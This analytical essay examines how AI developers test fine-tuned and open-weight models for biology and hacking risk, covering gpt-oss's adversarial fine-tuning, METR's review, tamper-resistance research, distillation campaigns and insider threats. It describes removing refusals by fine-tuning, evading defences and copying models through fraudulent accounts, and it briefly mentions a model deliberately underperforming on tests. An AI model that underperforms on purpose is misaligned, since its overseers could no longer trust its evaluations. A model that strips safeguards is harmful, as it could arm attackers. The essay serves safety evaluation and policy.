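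The successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, came out in September alongside an ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google says the two have "the same foundational intelligence" and that the Cyber model has more permissive safeguards and is open only to trusted defenders. This could mean one set of weights behind two sets of filters, like Anthropic's pair, or two models fine-tuned differently from a common starting point. If the weights are the same, a capability test of either model without its filters would cover both, but if they differ, the Cyber model would need its own test.

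Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for the ordinary version, does not mention the Cyber model. Its safety result relies on tests of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached none of Google's capability thresholds. Google DeepMind found no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the relevant fields and concluded that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to reach a threshold.

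Yet in the announcement, Google attributes some of the gains in both models to "rigorous training" in cybersecurity and calls the Cyber model its most capable in that field. The two accounts are compatible if most of the improvement was in finding and patching vulnerabilities, which Google says it prioritised over exploitation. But attackers also have to find vulnerabilities, so a published threshold assessment of the Cyber model itself would be useful.

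### A biology variant with its parent's scores beside it

OpenAI published a much fuller comparison for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology and drug research made by further training GPT-5.5 on life-science data. OpenAI's footnote on versions of its own models didn't exempt this one from additional safety measures, because GPT-5.5 already counted as High in biology. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for both models, and for GPT-5.5 Pro, on six tests relevant to biological weapons.

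| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
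| Designing DNA sequences | 13.8% | 13.6% | 16.5% |

OpenAI says that Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology, but by its own figures Rosalind also trailed by less than a point on two others. Rosalind's nine-point gain on TroubleshootingBench is more important, because that test covers practical knowledge that scientists pick up in the lab. Lacking that knowledge could hold back an amateur trying to make a weapon. Rosalind also beat GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer.

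OpenAI had not trained Rosalind on virology or on creating biological threats. Ordinary training for legitimate customers was apparently enough to raise a score that matters for weapons, and extra computing power did not fully make up for the lack of that training. This is some evidence against assuming that a parent model that doesn't refuse requests and has good tools will show everything a fine-tuned version can do. However, it is a single result on a fairly small test, and the virology score fell.

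OpenAI did not retest Rosalind for AI self-improvement, another danger in its framework, but relied on GPT-5.5's result because the new training data was about biology. That reasoning seems sound for ability, since biology papers are unlikely to teach a model to do AI research. OpenAI also published no results for general behaviour outside biology, reasoning that Rosalind had abilities comparable to GPT-5.5's and the same safety training. This argument is weaker because training on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. Repeating the safety training reduces that risk, but testing is needed to show by how much.

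OpenAI did make a new decision about Rosalind's safeguards. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse clear requests for help with a weapon. OpenAI also left out the automatic monitors that can block a dangerous answer in real time. Instead, it checks each organisation's purpose, governance and security before granting access. Government bodies working on biodefence have a separate route to the same model, with the same weights.

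The group of users can also change after the decision. OpenAI approved Rosalind in June as a limited research preview, and on 11 September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). Axios reports that in cybersecurity, OpenAI is letting companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their own products and services. OpenAI vets those companies, but their customers may also benefit from the models' skills, and someone has to decide how much those customers can do with them.

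| Version | Do its weights differ from the parent's? | Ability in the field | Safeguards and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, beside Fable 5.1 | No | The same | Looser safeguards; vetted users |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May preview | Yes | Almost unchanged on CyberGym | Fewer refusals; selected defenders |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version | Yes | Higher, especially in exploitation | Fewer refusals; selected defenders |
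| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Probably, if OpenAI trained it as it did GPT-5.5-Cyber | Below the parent on at least one test | Responds to most advanced requests; vetted defenders |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Yes | Higher | Governments and trusted partners |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Unclear from Google's announcement | Google's most capable cyber model | Looser safeguards; trusted defenders |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Yes | Higher in laboratory troubleshooting, slightly lower in virology | Fewer refusals, no real-time blocking; approved organisations |
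| A customer's own version | Yes | Depends on the training data | Refusals may have weakened; whoever the customer admits |

### Versions that customers train

The weights differ in every version that a customer fine-tunes, even if the service trains only an adapter.

OpenAI's service offers three training methods, all limited to models well behind the current frontier. They are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which customers supply pairs of answers and mark the better one in each.

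OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service, and says that since 2 July 2026 organisations have been able to start a new training job only if they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Training ends in January, but some models customised before then could run for much longer. By early August OpenAI had announced no retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, and it normally gives at least six months' notice for such models. A hospital-letter model made from either could therefore still be in use well into 2027.

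According to Tessl, a software vendor that wrote about OpenAI's decision, business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock customers get Claude through Amazon rather than directly from Anthropic. Before relying on Anthropic's tests of the parent model, they would want to know whether Anthropic or Amazon checks the training data and the finished model, and what happens if a check fails.

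OpenAI's screening of finished fine-tuned models checks the content of their outputs, not their capabilities. That may be a sensible priority for models as old as GPT-4.1, but it would be a poor choice for a customer's version of a model near a capability threshold.

Customers can run their own tests, and they know better than OpenAI what their users will ask. But OpenAI is also closing Evals, the part of its platform where they can do this. Existing tests become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the dashboard shuts down on 30 November, more than a month before the last fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI recommends moving to another tool, Promptfoo. A company that fine-tunes a model in December will therefore have to compare it with the original model in another tool.

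### How many questions a test needs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has set its threshold at 60%, and a fine-tuned version answers 110 of 200 questions correctly, which is 55%. It looks safely below the threshold. But the testers could have written a different 200 questions, and the version might have done somewhat better or worse on those. For a score p on n questions, the 95% interval is roughly

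p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 55% on 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the interval runs from about 48% to 62%. That includes the 60% threshold, so the test has not ruled out that the version crossed it. With the same score on 800 questions, the margin would be about 3.5 points and the interval about 52% to 58%, which would rule out a crossing on this test.

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so tests need many more questions as scores approach the threshold. A version that scores 55% needs about 380 questions to bring the top of the interval below 60%, and one that scores 58% needs about 2,340. Good questions are also slow to write. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used, altered any that came from publications, and invented realistic mistakes for the model to find. Other experts then reviewed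 their work.

That work produced 156 questions. By the same formula, Rosalind's score of 53.3% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, and the true margin may be larger because the questions come in groups of three about the same procedure. The nine-point gain over GPT-5.5 is probably more reliable than this margin suggests, because both models answered the same questions. Measuring how reliable it is would require comparing their answers question by question, but OpenAI published only the totals.

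The interval also accounts only for random variation in which questions the testers chose. If they prompted the model badly, or it deliberately underperformed, using 800 questions would narrow the interval without correcting the resulting error.

### Testing thousands of versions

A developer with a popular fine-tuning service has this problem with many models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers have made 3,000 versions and the developer gives each one 800 questions. That would produce 2.4 million answers to grade. Computers could do much of the grading, but the longer studies with human experts would not be feasible for so many versions.

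The shorter test would misclassify too many versions. If all 3,000 had a true score of 55%, more than 250 would still reach the 60% threshold on 200 questions by luck, and someone would have to investigate each one. A version with a true score of 62% would fall below the threshold about one time in four.

The developer could test a random sample instead. This works well for learning what fine-tuning usually does, such as whether it weakens refusals on average, but much less well for finding a few dangerous versions among thousands of harmless ones. If 28 of the 3,000 were dangerous and the developer tested 300 at random, it would have about a 5% chance of missing all 28. If only one was dangerous, the chance of missing it would be 90%.

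Automatic triggers can target testing better. The developer could give a version the full test if its training data is about virology or hacking, if the customer trained it for an unusually long time, or if it scores well above its parent on a short test. The trigger should depend on the subject of the data, not only on whether the content is harmful. Rosalind's training data was meant for beneficial research, so a filter for dangerous instructions might have passed all of it, while a simple check for biology would have sent the model for testing.

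But checking the subject of the customer's data won't protect the model's refusals, because harmless data can weaken them too. To check refusals, the developer needs a cheap test of every version, like the one OpenAI runs, repeated a few times because a single safety score can vary so much. Neither this test nor a program that sorts the data by subject requires anyone to read the data, which matters to a hospital whose letters contain patients' names and diagnoses.

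## Worst-case testing before weights are released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer screen customers' training data, retest a suspicious version or withdraw a bad one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released that August, which people now download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

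Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards that might justify releasing a capable model. A developer can supply filters and monitors along with the weights, but users can leave them switched off. Refusals are trained into the model, but further training can remove them. The developer therefore has to base the release decision largely on what the model can do without refusals.

The test also has to assume a more skilled attacker. Tse and colleagues divide the possible users of an open model into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on other people's tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. An open release reaches all four, and they can help each other. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result online, where a novice can download it. In the notation used earlier, the novice's set A now includes whatever experts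 have made and shared. So even if the main worry is an amateur with a pathogen, the test has to allow for fine-tuning by specialists.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, developers of open models mostly estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what gpt-oss could do after a determined attacker had retrained it. They asked how it would compare with models people could already use, how much its scores could rise with better elicitation, and how easily someone outside OpenAI could do the same.

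OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect training data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers acted as the attacker themselves and used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, so they were probably more skilled than most real attackers would be.

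OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Dombrowski's team had damaged their models when they removed safeguards by fine-tuning. OpenAI's result suggests that a careful attacker can avoid much of that damage.

They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version to answer a mixture of public and in-house questions using a web browser. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

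OpenAI did no special training for AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks. The model was far from the High threshold for that danger, and its original training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI tested the ordinary model and the refusal-free variant and judged that both were clearly below the threshold.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues used four tests of their own to compare the fine-tuned model with a refusal-free o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

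| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | Lower | About the same as all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
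| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The second test shows why testing only the released model would have been misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts' 54%, even after the extra training on protocols.

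SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The paper's summary says that the fine-tuned model "underperforms" o3, which is true of OpenAI's own tests taken together but not of SecureBio's.

The researchers also looked for easy ways to raise the scores further. They had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not help on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they reported trying it.

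### The hacking results

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They gave it a browser but blocked sites that contained solutions. The training made little difference. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Supervised fine-tuning and more elaborate scaffolding never added more than four percentage points. Retrying was more promising, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That is probably too many for an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

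They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps. Every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. This is good evidence that none of them could carry out such an attack alone in August 2025, but a test on which every model scores zero cannot show whether fine-tuning produced a modest improvement.

### From "below o3" to "below High"

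OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues did not formally rate the model, and they say a formal rating also depends on threat models and safeguards. They argued that the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High for both biology and hacking.

The argument is convincing for hacking, where o3 was well below the High threshold and no version of gpt-oss scored better than o3. It is weaker for biology, where the fine-tuned model roughly equalled o3 on the outside tests, so whether it was safely below High depends on how far below High o3 was. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, released only weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology as a precaution, so the threshold was not far beyond what the company's models could do.

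### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on the method while there was still time to change it. One reviewer, METR, published its account in October 2025. It had seen an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR also met the researchers to ask questions, but it did not run the tests itself.

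OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR considered only biology and hacking, the two dangers for which OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, and did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review was therefore a check on OpenAI's experimental method, not an independent finding that gpt-oss was safe.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI fully adopted five of those six:

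- It corrected ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and ran all the models on it again.
- It added the training data with errors inserted into protocols.
- It showed, for one biology test, how scores changed when the model had more computing power to answer.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed budget, skills and data.
- It reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps separate refusals from lack of ability.

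METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. If that one test had done much to keep o3 below High, an error in it could have affected the rating of o3 and the argument about gpt-oss. (o3 was also below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which was new.)

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High and to justify them. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to High.

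OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight, and the ninth may be the one on criteria, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI was most selective about additional evaluations, adopting two of the six METR suggested.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did ask it to remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the missing criteria. OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential, which is fairly normal, but here the rule kept readers from seeing whether the paper had become less specific on the point METR most wanted explained.

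### What a worst-case test can miss

Tse and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, saying they give "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could get out of a model. This overstates what the tests show, because a fine-tuned score is still only a lower bound, and another team may get more out of the same model.

Wallace and colleagues list several things a better-prepared attacker might improve. Their training dataset was fairly small and left out some important skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning and did not try further pretraining on biology documents, which may be more useful for supplying missing facts. A government could also spend far more than the assumed attacker.

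A developer with no bad intentions may pose a greater danger than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases its own weights. Such a start-up could have more money and better data than that attacker, and a malicious user could download its model for free. Rosalind, OpenAI's own biology model, shows that legitimate training can raise a score relevant to weapons.

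Better tools will also become available after the release. Developers can repeat their tests, and Tse and colleagues want them to do so whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. A worrying result can lead to new restrictions on a closed model, but for an open one it can only inform warnings, defences elsewhere and the decision about the next release. The developer of an open model therefore has to make any allowance for future tools when it first decides whether to release the weights.

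Another limitation is the standard of comparison. OpenAI gave a lot of weight to marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models. This is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already on Hugging Face. The comparison was also somewhat cautious, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open rivals. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, making the risk added by gpt-oss seem smaller.

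But a standard based on existing open models can rise with each release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger threshold is 60%, the best open model scores 50%, and every developer considers a 3-point improvement too small to matter. The next four releases could score 53%, 56%, 59% and 62%. The fourth would cross the threshold even though no developer had made an improvement it considered significant. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers must also consider absolute risk.

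Comparison with closed models has a different weakness. The researchers used the refusal-free o3 to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. That attacker risks being noticed and losing access, but someone running gpt-oss at home does not, so two models with the same score can pose different risks. Closed models have also become much more capable since August 2025, and OpenAI now rates several of them High, so an open model could be weaker than all of those and still be above the High threshold.

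### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

If refusals disappear so easily, a developer might try to build a more durable safeguard into the weights. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One changes a finished model so that it resists harmful training or "unlearns" dangerous knowledge. The other keeps that knowledge out of the model from the start.

Methods for making a model resist harmful fine-tuning have a poor record. Casper and colleagues say that inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more. When other researchers attack the same methods, even the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Methods that hold out longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored knowledge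 that a model had supposedly unlearned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried the second approach. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by discarding every document containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and put back those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

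The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model did not see the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

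The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge. A company fine-tuning a filtered model on hospital letters would therefore be unlikely to bring the dangerous knowledge back by accident.

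Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research but a small obstacle for a serious attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At the price in the hacking study described earlier (less than $36 for eight hours on one processor), that comes to roughly $150. A larger model would cost more to attack, but the attacker in OpenAI's study had at least a million dollars. Casper and colleagues think obtaining suitable training data might be a bigger barrier than computing costs, but they say this is unclear.

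Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. The researchers point out that a person who has the passage could read it without the model's help. A novice might still need the model to find the right passage and explain it, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a large model can do this in a field it knows nothing about.

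OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way, and found that the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing every flagged document, so this result may be compatible with the earlier one. Together, they mean that knowing only that a developer filtered its training data is not enough to judge a model.

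Filtering may also work for only some dangers. Much of biology consists of particular findings that a model has to read somewhere, so developers can leave them out of the training data. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming and from defending computers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering reduces the help a model could give with dangerous work.

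Newer studies have not found a finished model that reliably resists tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that recent defences remain vulnerable to fairly simple attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, partly because earlier studies used such different attacks and measures that nobody could compare their claims. A defence that survives 10,000 steps in one study may be weaker than one that survives 500 in another, if the second study used a stronger attack.

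### Testing before recent open-weight releases

Other developers did not quickly follow the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss study. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation included results from tests in which the developer had tampered with the model. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. The other developers may have run tampering tests without reporting them, but anyone deciding whether to use or host their models had no results to consult.

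Thinking Machines, which offers a fine-tuning service called Tinker, did report such tests in July 2026 for its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that the altered versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Among them, FAR.AI covered the same dangers and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

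Thinking Machines calls this a study of "worst-case capabilities", but the training it describes only removed refusals. It does not mention training the models in biology or hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Removing refusals may be enough to test the worst case for a model well behind the frontier, since field-specific training added little to gpt-oss's hacking scores. But Thinking Machines gives no scores, so readers can't see how close the comparison with other open models was.

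The company also bases its conclusion almost entirely on marginal risk. It says that Inkling is not among the most capable models and that people can already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields. It accepts that this reasoning will have to change as its models improve.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was a harder case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and close to the 85.6% of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had offered only to selected defenders in June. It trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks. Different test set-ups may explain some of these differences, and finding a flaw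 is only part of an attack. Even so, Z.ai could not have reassured anyone merely by pointing out that similar open models already existed.

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company released the weights afterwards. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI has an interest here, since it wrote Tse and colleagues' framework with Z.ai.

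That framework, published after the release, says that developers should treat tests under adversarial fine-tuning "as a necessary step for open-weight release". It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of releasing a model in stages, but its account of the release does not mention testing a fine-tuned version. An attacker would have started by removing the safeguards that Z.ai strengthened during those two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The delay was more useful to defenders, who had time to look for vulnerabilities before attackers got the same tool.

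A longer staged release could also show what people would do with the weights. Thinking Machines suggests that developers offer hosted fine-tuning before publishing the weights, so that they can watch how customers adapt the model while they can still withdraw it. The company would benefit commercially from this, but Casper and colleagues see a similar use for it. They expect a developer at this stage to put few restrictions on customers' training data, because it wants to observe realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing.

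## Should fine-tuning tests be reserved for released weights?

Few people object to fine-tuning an open model for dangerous work before its release. The disagreement is about closed models. OpenAI has not explained why it dropped its promise to fine-tune those too, but a good case for the narrower rule would run roughly like this:

1. A test should give the testers the same access to the model that an attacker will have.
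2. Without the weights, nobody can fine-tune a model unseen by its developer.
3. A developer that offers hosted fine-tuning can screen the training data, monitor the finished versions and withdraw them.
4. A refusal-free variant with good tools already shows nearly all the ability that fine-tuning would add.
5. Nobody will steal the weights.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 form a single argument that attackers will be unable to fine-tune a closed model in secret, so testers don't need to fine-tune it. Premise 4 is a separate argument. If it is true, the ordinary test gives roughly the right answer even when an attacker fine-tunes the model. A critic therefore has to weaken premise 4 and at least one of the others.

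The two arguments partly conflict, though. If premise 4 were simply true, OpenAI could have skipped the biology and hacking training when it tested gpt-oss. A defender could answer that an open release is permanent, so even a small chance of missing something justifies the extra test. That is reasonable, but it means the narrower rule relies on that chance being small enough to accept when the weights are not released.

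Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that fine-tuning would lift a certain model over a threshold that the ordinary test placed it under. If the weights are public, dangerous people will certainly have them, so skipping the test carries a 10% risk of arming those people with a model that the developer has underrated. If the weights are private and there is a 2% chance that such people get to fine-tune the model anyway, the risk falls to 0.2%. At 20% it would be 2%, which is a lot when the harm in question is thousands of deaths. (This treats the two chances as unrelated. In practice, thieves probably prefer the most capable models.)

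### Who counts as an attacker

OpenAI applied the first premise when it released its open models. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reasons that malicious people could modify the models, so a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of feasible ways to do so, including fine-tuning. By the same logic, testers can ignore a modification that nobody can make. A company that tested for it anyway might hold back a useful model because of a danger that could not arise.

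The premise that testers should have the same access as an attacker is hard to fault, but it also applies to some closed models, which its defenders may not want. OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that its approach to models at the Critical level must be robust to malicious people inside the company as well as outside. Some of a developer's employees can retrain models as part of their jobs. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how such a person might strip a model's safety filters and use it for a large cyberattack, or get the weights to a foreign government. On that premise, testers should fine-tune a closed model that might be near Critical, because the attacker may be an employee.

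A defender of limiting the tests to released weights can reply that an insider has much less freedom than someone with a downloaded copy. OpenAI screens its staff, logs access to the weights and lists approval by more than one person among its controls. An insider who tried to train a frontier model on pathogen data over several days would need a lot of the company's hardware and have to hide the job from colleagues. These controls make an insider attack less likely, but they don't reduce what the insider could get out of the model, which is what a capability test is supposed to estimate.

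### Copying a model through its outputs

The second premise is true of the closed model itself. But someone without the weights can still transfer some of its abilities to another model by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors can distill them without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to siphon US tech* reports that the campaigns ran for weeks to months, and that the three developers had not replied to Fox by publication. Anthropic competes with them and has an interest in the accusation, but three American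 security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader one in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hide their customers' identities, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

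Nobody has established how much ability the companies gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News reports that Anthropic cannot quantify them precisely. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says the gain is also unclear for Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose abilities may owe more to its developers' ingenuity than to distillation. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of hazardous chemistry, found that training open models on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model.

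Distillation can copy a model's abilities into another model even when the original's weights are private. Anthropic expects that distilled models will mostly lack the original's safeguards, and Chinese developers have tended to release their weights, so the public may be able to fine-tune the copies. Z.ai, one of the six companies the agencies name, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

But it is a weaker objection to OpenAI's testing rule. Fine-tuning the closed model would not measure what a competitor's model had learned from it. If the closed model never shows an ability without special training, nobody can copy that ability from its answers. To measure the danger from distillation, a developer would have to train an open model on answers from its own closed model and then test the open one. Neither the 2023 promise nor the current rule requires that.

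### Catching a dangerous customer in time

The third premise has support from AI Lab Watch, which disliked much of OpenAI's 2025 framework. It considers misuse in biology and hacking relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, since small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before anything large. This seems right for much of cybercrime, because a gang that fine-tunes a model to break into companies will probably attack several small ones first.

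The argument that a developer can withdraw a model it hosts is less convincing for the harms that the Preparedness Framework was written to prevent. OpenAI tracks a danger under the framework only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is immediate once it happens, or inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. The power to withdraw a model is least useful against such harms. Someone preparing a pathogen may do nothing visible to outsiders before releasing it, so the developer would have to recognise the preparation from the training data or from later conversations.

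A defender could say that this is feasible, since making a pathogen takes a long time and many questions. A fine-tuning job is also more conspicuous than a chat, because the customer must hand over the whole dataset. But 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggest that closing an account does not stop a determined customer. OpenAI's check of finished versions also tests only what they are willing to write and doesn't measure their ability. The premise holds only for a developer that screens for dangerous subjects as well as dangerous content.

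Much of this will soon matter little in practice for OpenAI, because the company is closing its fine-tuning service. The closure makes OpenAI's narrower rule easier to defend than it was in April 2025. That defense doesn't apply to developers that still sell fine-tuning, and OpenAI could reopen the service for a stronger model.

### Whether the weights will stay private

No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but a victim might not notice a theft, or might notice it and not announce it.

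OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes substantial defences, including encrypting the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, restricting outgoing connections by default, and hiring outsiders to try to break in. The company also holds standard security certificates, which show that it manages security systematically but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. When OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might be at the Critical level, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced further encryption and protection for the weights of the company's more capable models.

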